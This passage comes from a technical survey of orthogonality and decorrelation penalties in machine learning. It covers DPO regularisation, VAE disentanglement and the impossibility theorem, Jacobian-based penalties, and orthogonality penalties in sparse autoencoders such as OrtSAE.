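The squared entries of KKᵀ and KᵀK have the same sum, so penalties on their squared off-diagonal entries differ only in the diagonals they leave out. If training fixes the lengths of all rows and columns of K, the penalties differ by a constant and have the same minima. Garrido and colleagues showed that SimCLR, which pushes the representations of different inputs apart, could match VICReg's accuracy after careful tuning.

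Without fixed lengths, one penalty can be zero while the other is not. Suppose one input produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and another produces (0, 0, 1, 1). These activation vectors are orthogonal, so L_input is zero, but the first two neurons always have the same value. Activation vectors for different inputs can also be orthogonal without each neuron representing a single concept. Rotating all the activations can make every neuron mix several concepts without changing the cosines between inputs, so no measure based only on those cosines can detect the difference.

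This is a problem for Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*. They took 1 minus the cosine similarity between activations from different inputs as a proxy for monosemanticity. They then added a related penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses so that it favours the better one. The penalty is

‖zzᵀ − I‖²_F

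with a weight of 0.0001. If each row of z contains the normalised activations for one input, as their proxy suggests, zzᵀ contains the cosines between inputs. They call the combined method DecPO.

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, as judged by GPT-3.5, an older language model. On the Toxicity dataset, an answer passed if it continued a toxic prompt without refusing or being toxic itself. The L1 method encourages sparsity by adding to DPO a penalty on the absolute values of the activations.

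| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 56 | 58 | 57 |

DecPO also had the highest score for all three models on two other datasets, one about reframing negative thoughts and one about avoiding flattery. Yan and colleagues write that L1 was worse than DecPO in every setting, but L1 was slightly better for Llama 3 on Toxicity. In the base model, L1 achieved half of DecPO's improvement without any decorrelation.

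The size of the improvement is also uncertain. All the Toxicity scores are whole numbers, which suggests that the test used about 100 prompts. With that many, the difference between 44 and 56 would have a standard error of about 7 points if the two sets of answers were independent. The results also depended strongly on which single layer Yan and colleagues applied the penalty to. Still, the penalty probably helped, because the gains were consistent across models and datasets. Yan and colleagues suggest that it reduces overfitting to the preference data, which it could do without making neurons more interpretable.

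Their theoretical argument for the proxy starts from the linear model Z = WX, where each column of X contains the feature strengths of one input. The inner products between inputs are then

ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX

If each input has exactly one active feature, each feature appears once, and all strengths are 1, then X is the identity and ZᵀZ equals the Gram matrix WᵀW, so in this special case the proxy measures overlap between feature directions. Yan and colleagues assume only that XᵀX = I and that WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D, and conclude that ZᵀZ = D. In general, this conclusion also requires all the directions to have the same length. Even then, the result shows only that feature directions are orthogonal, and neurons can still be polysemantic when they are.

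Real texts also share features. Suppose two French texts on different topics each have two active features of strength 1, one for French and one for the topic. If all the feature directions are orthogonal, the texts' activations have a cosine of 0.5. This similarity correctly reflects the shared language, but it increases the penalty. Reducing the cosine would mean weakening the French feature or giving the topic directions a negative dot product.

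The experimental support for the proxy is weak too. Yan and colleagues found that DPO increased the proxy in Llama 2, and that its trend across layers resembled that of another measure of monosemanticity. But they calculated the other measure on GPT-2 models, because it uses bias terms that Llama models lack. They also listed the words most closely associated with prominent neurons after DecPO. In the last layer these included "killed", "attacked" and "injured", but the paper gives no matching list for ordinary DPO, so the penalty may not be the cause of these associations.

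### A sparse autoencoder without a decoder

An SAE has to rebuild its input, so its latents cannot all be constant. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, removes the decoder and uses variance and decorrelation penalties to prevent collapse. The network has a single layer, u = ReLU(Wx + b), and its loss is

−log Σⱼ exp(−uⱼ) − λ₁ Σⱼ log Var(uⱼ) + λ₂ ‖Corr(u) − I‖²_F

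Here uⱼ represents the distance from the input to a learned prototype, so zero means a close match. The first term is low if each input is close to at least one prototype. The second grows without limit as the variance of any output approaches zero. The third is the sum of squared correlations between different outputs.

Oursland trained versions with 64 outputs on images of single handwritten digits. An output counted as dead if its variance was below 0.01.

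| Terms in the loss | Dead outputs | Sum of squared correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype term only | 64 | not reported |
| Prototype and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| All three | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and decorrelation | 0 | 28 |

The sum would be 4,032 if all the outputs were perfectly correlated. A sum of 1,875 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.68, and a sum of 29 to 0.08. The variance term therefore keeps the outputs from becoming constant, and the decorrelation term reduces duplication among them.

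A linear classifier that used the outputs of the full version recognised 93.4% of the digits, compared with 90.3% for a basic SAE of the same width and about 92% for the raw pixels. The weights of many outputs looked like whole digits, while the SAE's encoder weights looked mostly like noise. This comparison of weights somewhat favours the new method, because an SAE's decoder directions are usually better candidates for its features. On a typical image, 27% of the outputs were nonzero, compared with 50% for the SAE. Because an output of zero means a close match in the new method, a typical image matched about 73% of the prototypes, which is not sparse in the usual sense.

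Unlike the SAEs used on language models, which have many more latents than the activations have dimensions, the model in this experiment has only 64 outputs for 784-pixel images. It also has no decoder, so it provides no learned directions for steering. When Oursland used the transposed encoder weights to reconstruct the images, the error was more than five times the SAE's. On text, the decorrelation term would penalise latents that accurately represent related concepts, such as Paris and France.

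### Penalties that use labels

Labels can specify which part of a representation should hold which concept, which decorrelation alone does not do. One approach divides the representation into blocks and penalises only the overlap between them. *Learning Controllable Disentangled Representations with Decorrelation Regularization* (Song, Koyejo and Zhang, 2019) trains an image autoencoder whose representation has a block y that predicts labelled attributes, such as glasses or a smile, and a block z for everything else. To add glasses to a face, a user raises one entry of y, leaves z unchanged and decodes the result. This works only if z contains no information about the glasses.

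An earlier penalty, cross-covariance, is half the sum of the squared covariances between every entry of y and every entry of z. Entries within the same block may be correlated. Song and colleagues replaced it with distance covariance, which also detects nonlinear dependence. For a batch of N images, it starts from the distances between their blocks,

aₙₘ = ‖yₙ − yₘ‖,  bₙₘ = ‖zₙ − zₘ‖

Subtracting the row and column averages from each table and adding back its overall average gives Aₙₘ and Bₙₘ. The penalty is (1/N²) Σₙ Σₘ AₙₘBₙₘ. If y takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and z = y², the cross-covariance is zero, but this penalty is about 0.10. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the blocks are independent.

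Block penalties are also useful for separating what two datasets share from what is private to each, or causal factors from irrelevant ones. *On the Effects of Irrelevant Variables in Treatment Effect Estimation* (Khan, Schaffernicht and Stork, 2024) uses four encoders to predict the effects of medical and other treatments. Three encoders represent factors that influence the choice of treatment, the outcome or both, and the fourth represents irrelevant variables. The paper reports more accurate predictions than those of earlier methods, especially when the data contain many irrelevant variables.

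Their orthogonality penalty compares the encoders' weights rather than their activations. For each encoder, it multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers, takes absolute values and averages them into one number per input variable. It then adds up the inner products between these averages for all six pairs of encoders. Because the averages cannot be negative, the penalty is zero only if no two encoders use the same variable. This suits tables of patient data in which each variable belongs to one factor, as Khan and colleagues assume, but it would not suit images, where every pixel can depend on many factors. Even when the penalty is zero, two encoders can have correlated activations if they use different but correlated variables.

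Another group of penalties makes the classes of a classifier orthogonal. *OLÉ* (2017) encourages examples of the same class to cluster and different classes to be orthogonal. Ranasinghe, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Projection Loss*, use cosine similarities for the same purpose:

(1 − s) + |d|

Here s is the average cosine between examples of the same class in a batch, and d is the average between examples of different classes. Positive and negative cosines can cancel in this definition of d, so three equally common classes with pairwise cosines of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 would have d = 0. The published code avoids this by taking the absolute value of each cosine before averaging. Ranasinghe and colleagues report improvements in ordinary classification, learning from few examples and resistance to wrong labels.

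Classifiers tend to approach a different arrangement late in training, after they have fitted nearly all the training examples. In this state, known as neural collapse, the activations for each class gather around the class average. The C class averages, measured from the overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them. If their length is 1, their sum has a squared length of C + C(C − 1) cos θ. Since the sum is zero,

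cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

This is the widest separation that C directions can have at equal angles. Ranasinghe and colleagues object to these negative cosines because the task assumes that the classes are unrelated. The cosine is −1 for two classes, but only −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for 100, so the objection matters little when there are many classes.

The two arrangements are compatible because their angles are measured from different points. If C class averages of length 1 are orthogonal when measured from zero, subtracting their mean gives vectors with squared length 1 − 1/C and inner products of −1/C. The cosine between any two of these vectors is −1/(C − 1), as in neural collapse. ReLU activations have no negative entries, so the cosine between two class averages cannot be negative, and orthogonality is the widest equal separation possible. *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates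 the Perils of Overfitting* (Dean and Sarkar, 2024) uses this setting and penalises the average squared cosine between class averages.

Making classes orthogonal differs from making features orthogonal because classes can share features. Cats and dogs both have fur, and if fur has its own direction, it adds a positive amount to the inner product of the two class averages. To make the averages orthogonal, training has to remove the fur feature or cancel its effect with other features. This may make the classes easier to distinguish, but it may also remove a feature that a researcher might want to inspect.

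*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) replaces a normalisation layer in an image classifier with a module that whitens the activations and then rotates them so that each chosen axis aligns with a named concept. White activations stay white under any rotation, so the second step does not undo the first. This freedom to choose the rotation, which prevents VICReg from finding single-concept neurons, lets concept whitening align axes with concepts.

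The method still cannot fully separate correlated concepts. For two concepts with a correlation of 0.6, the rotation that best matches both axes to their concepts (the last code in the table of 2×2 examples) gives each axis a correlation of 0.95 with its own concept and 0.32 with the other. At a concept correlation of 0.9, these values become 0.85 and 0.53, so an axis labelled with one concept also carries a good deal of information about the other.

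## Independent and orthogonal latent variables in generative models

Concept whitening uses labels to choose a rotation. Researchers working on disentanglement in generative models mostly try to avoid labels, hoping that the right penalty will make each latent represent one factor. They can then check what a latent does by changing it and decoding the result.

### The VAE loss and its variants

For each image x, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every latent. It then draws the latent's value zⱼ from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these noisy values. The loss is

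reconstruction error + β × ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The ordinary VAE has β = 1. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, a standard normal distribution for each latent. A latent with mean 0 and variance 1 on every image is pure noise and adds nothing to the divergence. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 2.3, so the network uses a latent only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added divergence.

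β-VAE raises β above 1. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term splits into three parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and p is the prior. The first part is the information that the code carries about the image. The second is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the latents are independent. For two jointly normal latents with correlation ρ it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 0.22 at ρ = 0.6. The third part compares each latent separately with its prior.

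β-VAE penalises all three parts, including the information needed for a sharp reconstruction. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put extra weight on the total correlation alone. Computing it exactly would require the whole training set at every step, so both methods estimate it. FactorVAE trains a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, in which each latent's value comes from a different image. β-TCVAE uses a biased estimate from each batch.

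DIP-VAE penalises the covariance matrix C of the latents:

λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

The first sum is DeCov's penalty, and the two sums together push the latents towards whitening. DIP-VAE-I computes C from the means, and DIP-VAE-II computes it from the noisy samples. The noise is independent across latents, so it adds nothing to the off-diagonal entries of C, and the two versions differ only in which variances they control.

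### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone cannot identify the factors. The simplest case has two independent latents with standard normal distributions and a decoder G. Rotating the latents by 45° gives

z′₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  z′₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

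The rotated variables z′₁ and z′₂ are also independent and standard normal. A decoder G′ that first undoes the rotation and then applies G produces the same images with the same probabilities, so the images contain no evidence about which pair generated them. But changing z₁ alone changes both z′₁ and z′₂, so if a learning method finds z, its code is completely entangled with respect to z′.

The theorem extends this to any independent latents with a probability density, in four steps:

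1. Replace each latent by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result with an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each latent separately, and a rotation preserves the standard normal distribution, so the new latents have the same joint distribution as the old ones. The derivative of new latent i with respect to old latent j is Aᵢⱼ multiplied by nonzero factors, so every new latent depends on every old one. Infinitely many matrices A are suitable, and each gives a different entangled code.

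For two uniform latents and a 45° rotation, the point (0.5, 0.5) maps to itself. Raising only the first latent to 0.9 gives (1.28, 0) after the inverse normal CDF, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation and (0.82, 0.82) after the normal CDF, so both new latents move by the same amount.

The original and alternative codes have the same joint distribution, so they also have the same total correlation and covariance matrix. Any penalty that depends only on the distribution of the latents therefore has the same value for both. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinitely many images. The theorem allows a method to succeed if its assumptions about the decoder or the data happen to be right, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that disentanglement may still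 be achievable in practice.

### Twelve thousand trained models

To test the methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six objectives with six regularisation strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The objectives were the five described above and AnnealedVAE, which gradually increases how much information the code can carry.

On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. No objective was consistently best. Models with a poor regularisation strength often outscored models with a good one because of a better random seed.

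Good runs are also hard to identify without labels, because the disentanglement scores are computed from labelled factors. Locatello and colleagues tested measures that don't need labels, such as reconstruction error and total correlation, but found no clear relationship between them and the scores. They also tried to transfer good settings from one dataset to another. Settings chosen using the same dataset and score did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% when the settings came from a random dataset, and to 54.9%, hardly better than chance, when the score also differed.

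Stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the noisy samples but raised that of the means, which researchers normally use as the representation. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly. Noise in the samples can hide correlation between the means. For example, if the means of two latents have variance 0.01 and correlation 0.9, and the noise has variance 0.99, the samples have a correlation of only 0.009.

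Locatello and colleagues tested whether classifiers can learn from fewer examples when they use disentangled codes. They compared the accuracy of classifiers trained on 100 examples with that of classifiers trained on 10,000, and the gap was not reliably smaller for codes with higher disentanglement scores. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so models that disentangle better might give a different result.

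### Orthogonal directions from independent noise

Some VAEs align latents with factors far more often than a random rotation would. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced this to the encoder's noise. Designers usually make the noise in each latent independent because it is convenient to compute, which gives the encoder's distribution, or posterior, a diagonal covariance matrix. If the encoder could use any covariance matrix, rotating the latents would leave the loss unchanged, but the restriction to diagonal matrices breaks that symmetry.

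Let cⱼ = ∂G/∂zⱼ be the change in the decoded image per unit change in latent j. These vectors are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, its matrix of first derivatives. They act as feature directions in the space of pixels, although they can differ from image to image. To a first approximation, noise in the latents adds an expected squared error of

Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²

Smaller noise reduces this error but raises the KL term through −log σⱼ². Rolínek and colleagues hold the total of these logarithms fixed, which fixes the product of the noise variances. The best strategy is then to give less noise to latents with a larger effect, so that all the terms σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖² are equal. With d latents in use, the lowest possible error is

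d × (Πⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²)^(1/d)

The remaining way to reduce the error is to rotate the latents so that the product of the column lengths falls. A rotation does not change the volume of the box spanned by the columns. The product of their lengths is at least that volume, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal, so the noise favours orthogonal columns.

The table applies this to a linear decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). Rolínek and colleagues calculate the first two rows, and the third row shows the best possible rotation.

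| Latents | Squared column lengths | Absolute cosine | Lowest error, as a multiple of σ₁σ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 and 3 | 0.33 | 24.5 |
| Turned by 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 0.90 | 52.4 |
| Turned until orthogonal | 50.3 and 2.7 | 0 | 23.2 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the same choice, because it describes data by their principal axes, which are orthogonal. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) explains that a linear VAE with unrestricted noise can rotate its latents freely without changing the loss. With independent noise, the best decoder's columns lie along the principal axes, and only their order and signs are free. This holds only if the axes have different variances. Two orthogonal columns of equal length stay orthogonal under any rotation, so independent noise doesn't determine which rotation the decoder uses.

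As with decorrelation penalties, the principal axes may not match the factors. For example, if two correlated factors have orthogonal effects of equal size on the image, a linear VAE would learn their sum and their difference.

Rolínek and colleagues used dSprites to test the effect of independent noise. They measured disentanglement with a variant of MIG. Their distance to orthogonality is zero when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal.

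| Model | Disentanglement | Distance to orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with unrestricted noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Untrained random decoder | not applicable | 1.86 |

With unrestricted noise, β-VAE had a slightly higher disentanglement score than a plain autoencoder, but its columns were further from orthogonal. Across runs of the same β-VAE, disentanglement scores were higher when the columns were closer to orthogonal.

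Allen explains why the effect is unreliable. At the optimum, the inverse of the encoder's covariance matrix is

I + (1/βs²) E[JᵀJ − (x − G(z))ᵀH]

where J is the Jacobian, H contains the decoder's second derivatives, s² is the variance of the decoder's assumed noise and E averages over the codes for one image. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the inner products between columns. A diagonal covariance matrix forces only the average of the whole bracket to be diagonal, so nonzero inner products can cancel against the second term or against inner products at nearby codes. A larger β spreads each image's codes over a wider region, which makes the constraint apply more broadly but blurs the reconstructions. On dSprites, Allen obtained both sharp images and good disentanglement by starting with β = 1 and gradually reducing it to 0.001.

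### Penalties on a generator's derivatives

Other methods impose conditions on derivatives directly. They work with any generator, including those of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have no encoder. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, start from the idea that the effect of changing one latent should not depend on the others. For a single output of the generator, this means that the mixed second derivatives are zero. The penalty is

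Σᵢ≠ⱼ (∂²G/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ)²

An image has many outputs, and Peebles and colleagues take the largest penalty among them. To avoid computing every derivative, they draw a few random vectors v with entries of −1 or 1 and calculate

[G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

The variance of this quantity over different v is approximately twice the penalty. Two random vectors are usually enough.

Orthogonal Jacobian regularisation uses first derivatives instead. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, require that

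(∂G/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂G/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j

Their penalty sums the squares of these inner products, which they compute for the outputs of the generator's earlier layers instead of for the finished image.

If the condition holds for the finished image, small changes to two latents alter the pixels in orthogonal directions. Both latents can affect the same pixels, as long as the products of their changes sum to zero over the image. For example, moving a white square right on a black background brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens them along its left edge, while enlarging it brightens both edges. The products cancel, so position and size are orthogonal. Width and overall size are not, because increasing either one brightens the left and right edges.

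Some separate factors also fail the condition. For example, turning up a lamp brightens a whole room, including the wall, and repainting the wall a lighter colour also brightens the wall. A generator can satisfy the condition by using one latent for the wall's lightness and another for the brightness of everything else. In a real room, raising the second latent would mean turning up the lamp while darkening the wall.

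Either penalty can be zero when the other is not. A linear generator's second derivatives are all zero, so its Hessian penalty is zero even if its Jacobian columns are nearly parallel. In polar coordinates, where r and θ are the distance and direction of a point, the generator G(r, θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ) has the Jacobian columns (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), which are always orthogonal. But changing θ moves the point further when r is larger, so the mixed derivative is not zero, and neither is the Hessian penalty. This example contradicts Wei and colleagues' description of their penalty as an indirect and stronger form of the Hessian penalty.

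The comparison of the penalties used artificial scenes with either one object and four factors or two objects and ten factors. The VP score measures how well a classifier can tell which latent changed between two images. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training | VP, one object | FID, one object | VP, two objects | FID, two objects |
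|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27.2 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| Hessian penalty | 71.3 | 6.1 | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| Jacobian penalty | 76.9 | 4.9 | 48.8 | 10.7 |

Both penalties made the latents' effects easier to distinguish but somewhat reduced image quality. Latents can have distinct effects and still mix factors, as two latents rotated 45° from the factors do, so a high VP score is weak evidence that each latent controls one factor. The example images are more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues' method appeared to separate all five factors of dSprites, while the Hessian penalty mixed rotation with position and size with shape. In the two-object scenes, Peebles and colleagues found a latent that changed the colour of both objects at once.

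The penalties also switch off surplus latents, because a latent with no effect has zero derivatives. When a cube's position was the only factor that varied, the Hessian penalty effectively switched off all but one of 12 latents. The penalties could switch off a latent that controls a subtle but real factor for the same reason.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

A factor is identifiable if every model that fits the data recovers it, apart from its order among the latents and the scale on which it is measured. The impossibility theorem applies when the decoder can be any function and the only evidence is a collection of images. Researchers have found several kinds of extra information or restriction that rule out the re-mixed codes:

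- Auxiliary labels: suppose two factors have equal variances in daytime images but unequal ones at night. A 45° rotation leaves the daytime latents uncorrelated but makes the night-time ones correlated, so a model that requires independence in both conditions can reject it.
- Sparse changes: in successive video frames or other paired images, often only one factor changes. A re-mixed code would have to change several latents at once.
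- Interventions: an experimenter can set one factor and observe which latents respond.
- Restricted decoders: the decoder may have to add up separate contributions from the latents, or let each latent affect only a few pixels.

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists further decoder restrictions, including conformal maps, which preserve angles, and local isometries, which preserve small distances.

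An orthogonal Jacobian is a weaker restriction than either of these. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) introduced it as a principle for recovering independent factors and showed that it excludes a large class of re-mixed codes, but not all of them. For example, if the latents are normally distributed and a linear decoder has two orthogonal columns of equal length, any rotation of the two corresponding latents keeps the columns orthogonal and produces the same images. Allen cites a proof that conformal maps are identifiable but decoders with orthogonal columns, in general, are not.

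Allen therefore adds a second condition, that the length of column i depends only on latent i. Polar coordinates violate it because the column for θ has length r. Allen proves that the two conditions together are equivalent to disentanglement, defined as each latent controlling one independent component of the image distribution. With a further requirement that excludes ties, such as columns of equal length, the components are identifiable even with a normal prior.

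*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) keeps the orthogonal Jacobian but adds different assumptions. One limits how the directions of the Jacobian's columns can vary, by requiring that any interaction between latents already be visible when they vary one at a time. If the latents are independent, at most one can be normally distributed. If they are dependent, every combination of their values must be possible, even if some are rare.

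Simon and colleagues illustrate the last assumption with a ball on a rectangular field. Cartesian and polar coordinates both have orthogonal columns. Every combination of x and y occurs on the field, but not every combination of distance and angle, so only x and y satisfy the assumption. On a track shaped like part of a ring, only distance and angle would satisfy it. The factors this approach identifies therefore depend on which cases the data cover.

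The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues, which applies only without such assumptions, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to that result. They tested the theorem by training 720 flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Flows trained without the Jacobian penalty fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Flows trained with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. All the data came from generators with orthogonal Jacobians, so the experiment did not test how often real images satisfy that condition.

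### Benchmark results since 2025

Simon and colleagues also removed the source of orthogonality from a β-VAE by replacing its independent normal noise with noise from a flow, which can have almost any distribution. They kept the rest of the training the same. The table gives DCI disentanglement and its standard deviation over ten seeds.

| Model | dSprites | 3DShapes |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.53 ± 0.30 |
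| FactorVAE | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.30 |
| β-VAE with flow noise | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |

Adding the flow lowered the score by about half on dSprites and two-thirds on 3DShapes, even though it lets the latents match the independent prior more closely. This suggests that independence alone is not enough for a high score. The flow changes the shape of the noise as well as its correlations, so lost orthogonality may not explain the whole drop. But Rolínek and colleagues kept the noise normally distributed and found a similar drop. The scores of the three standard objectives differ by less than the variation between seeds in most comparisons, as in the 2018 study.

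*L-VAE* (Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural, 2025) casts doubt on the usual advice to raise β. In experiments that also varied the learning rate, batch size and length of training, raising β from 1 to 2 improved disentanglement on dSprites, but lower values, including values below 1, tended to do better on two more complex datasets, MPI3D and Isaac3D. The paper's own method learns β during training and was best or second best in most comparisons with five other VAEs.

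Roy and colleagues found a related problem when they compared autoencoders on five datasets. β-VAE did worse on complex datasets when there were nearly as many factors as latents. A strong KL penalty makes some latents uninformative, so too few may remain to represent the factors. No model was best on every dataset, though three seeds per combination were too few to reliably rank models with similar scores.

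They also measured how much the decoded image changed when they set one latent to a fixed value. Within each dataset, the image changed less on average in models with higher DCI disentanglement. The average includes latents that training had switched off, so the useful latents in these models may not have had weaker effects.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentanglement in Difference* that lowering the total correlation does not consistently improve disentanglement scores. They instead use a loss based on the changes each latent causes. They alter one latent of a GAN at a time, encode each resulting pair of images as a vector, and push the vectors for different latents apart. The method outperformed the standard VAEs on dSprites and 3DShapes. However, its loss, like the VP score, rewards latents for having distinct effects, and latents that mix several factors can also have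 distinct effects.

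## Orthogonality penalties in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can score a VAE on images with a handful of known factors, but they have no list of a language model's features to score an SAE against, and the SAE may have 65,536 latents. SAE training also encourages sparsity instead of independence. This tends to make latents specific, but it also rewards merging features that often occur together. A merged latent overlaps with the features it contains, so several groups have tried to prevent merging with orthogonality penalties.

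### Splitting, absorption and composition

The penalties target three faults of ordinary SAEs:

- Feature splitting: several latents divide one concept between them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, give the example of an SAE with latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics as a whole.
- Feature absorption: a general latent has arbitrary exceptions. A latent for words that start with E might fire on most of them but not on "elephant", because a latent for that one word also carries the information about its first letter.
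- Feature composition: one latent represents a combination of independent features, such as "red square", in place of separate latents for "red" and "square".

Absorption is the most troublesome problem for anyone who uses a latent as a detector. The examples on which the latent fires all look right, so checking them doesn't reveal the cases it misses.

First letters are convenient for testing splitting and absorption because every token's first letter is known. Researchers train a linear probe to predict a token's first letter from the activations, then look for latents that carry the same information. The splitting score is the number of latents needed per letter, ideally one. The absorption score measures how often a letter's main latents do not activate and a latent for the specific token supplies the first-letter information instead.

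Researchers measure composition in two ways. The first is to train a smaller SAE, called a MetaSAE, on the decoder directions of the original SAE. If the MetaSAE can rebuild those directions from a few shared parts, many of them are probably mixtures. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) cites an example from earlier work in which an "Einstein" latent broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". The second way is to find the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour, then average the results.

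### How sparsity merges "dog" and "animal"

Suppose a language model represents a dog as a + d, where a is the direction for "animal" and d is the direction for whatever sets dogs apart from other animals. Let a and d be orthogonal and of length 1, and let other animals produce only a. An SAE with two latents can rebuild both inputs perfectly with any of these dictionaries:

| Decoder directions | Latents active for a dog | Latents active for another animal | Cosine |
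|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (a + d)/√2 and (a − d)/√2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Sparsity favours the middle row. Its "animal" latent is silent for dogs, which is absorption. The L1 penalty of the basic SAE has the same preference, because the latents for a dog add up to 2 in the top row and only √2, or 1.41, in the middle one. Partial mixing also pays. If the second latent points along αa + d, the total for a dog is

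1 − α + √(1 + α²)

which falls steadily from 2 at α = 0 to 1.41 at α = 1. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for L1 and for TopK, which limits the number of active latents directly.

A strong enough orthogonality penalty rules out the middle row but does not favor either of the other two, so the choice between them depends on sparsity. If a fraction q of the animals are dogs, the top row needs 1 + q active latents on average and the bottom row needs 2 − q. The SAE therefore learns separate latents for a and d if fewer than half of the animals are dogs.

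This example supports Till's argument, cited in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), that an SAE may miss the true features if it does not keep its directions nearly orthogonal, because there are infinitely many ways to decompose a dense vector. But orthogonality helps here only because a and d are orthogonal in the language model.

The penalty also discourages some splitting. If an SAE has latents for dogs and cats but none for animals, their directions (a + d)/√2 and (a + c)/√2 share the animal component a, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

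When the latents are separate, representing each dog takes two active latents instead of one, so an SAE with a fixed number of active latents has to leave something else out. An orthogonality penalty should therefore make reconstruction slightly worse even when it leads to better features.

### The OrtSAE penalty

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added a penalty of this kind to a BatchTopK SAE. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token over a batch, but lets individual tokens use more or fewer. With 65,536 latents, comparing every direction with every other would take about four billion cosines at each training step. OrtSAE uses random subsets instead:

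1. Shuffle the latents and divide them into eight chunks of 8,192.
2. For each latent, find the largest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any other direction in the same chunk.
3. Square these values and average them over all latents.
4. Multiply the average by γ = 0.25 and add it to the loss.

The chunks reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of eight. Any two latents share a chunk in about one step in eight, so the penalty still acts on every overlapping pair many times during training. When a latent's nearest neighbour is in another chunk, the penalty acts on a more distant neighbour. Smaller chunks make the penalty less effective. The average nearest-neighbour cosine was about 0.20 with 64 chunks, compared with 0.10 with four.

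Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight. This worked about as well and lengthened training by 4% to 11%, depending on the number of chunks.

The cosines in step 2 keep their signs. In a chunk of thousands of directions, the largest cosine is practically always positive, so OrtSAE does not penalise opposite directions. This suits SAEs, because most have latents that are never negative and so may need opposite directions to represent opposite features. By contrast, the sum of squares that Miller and colleagues use does penalise opposite directions.

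### OrtSAE and Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption without any penalty on angles. Bussmann and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and named them after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested groups:

Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

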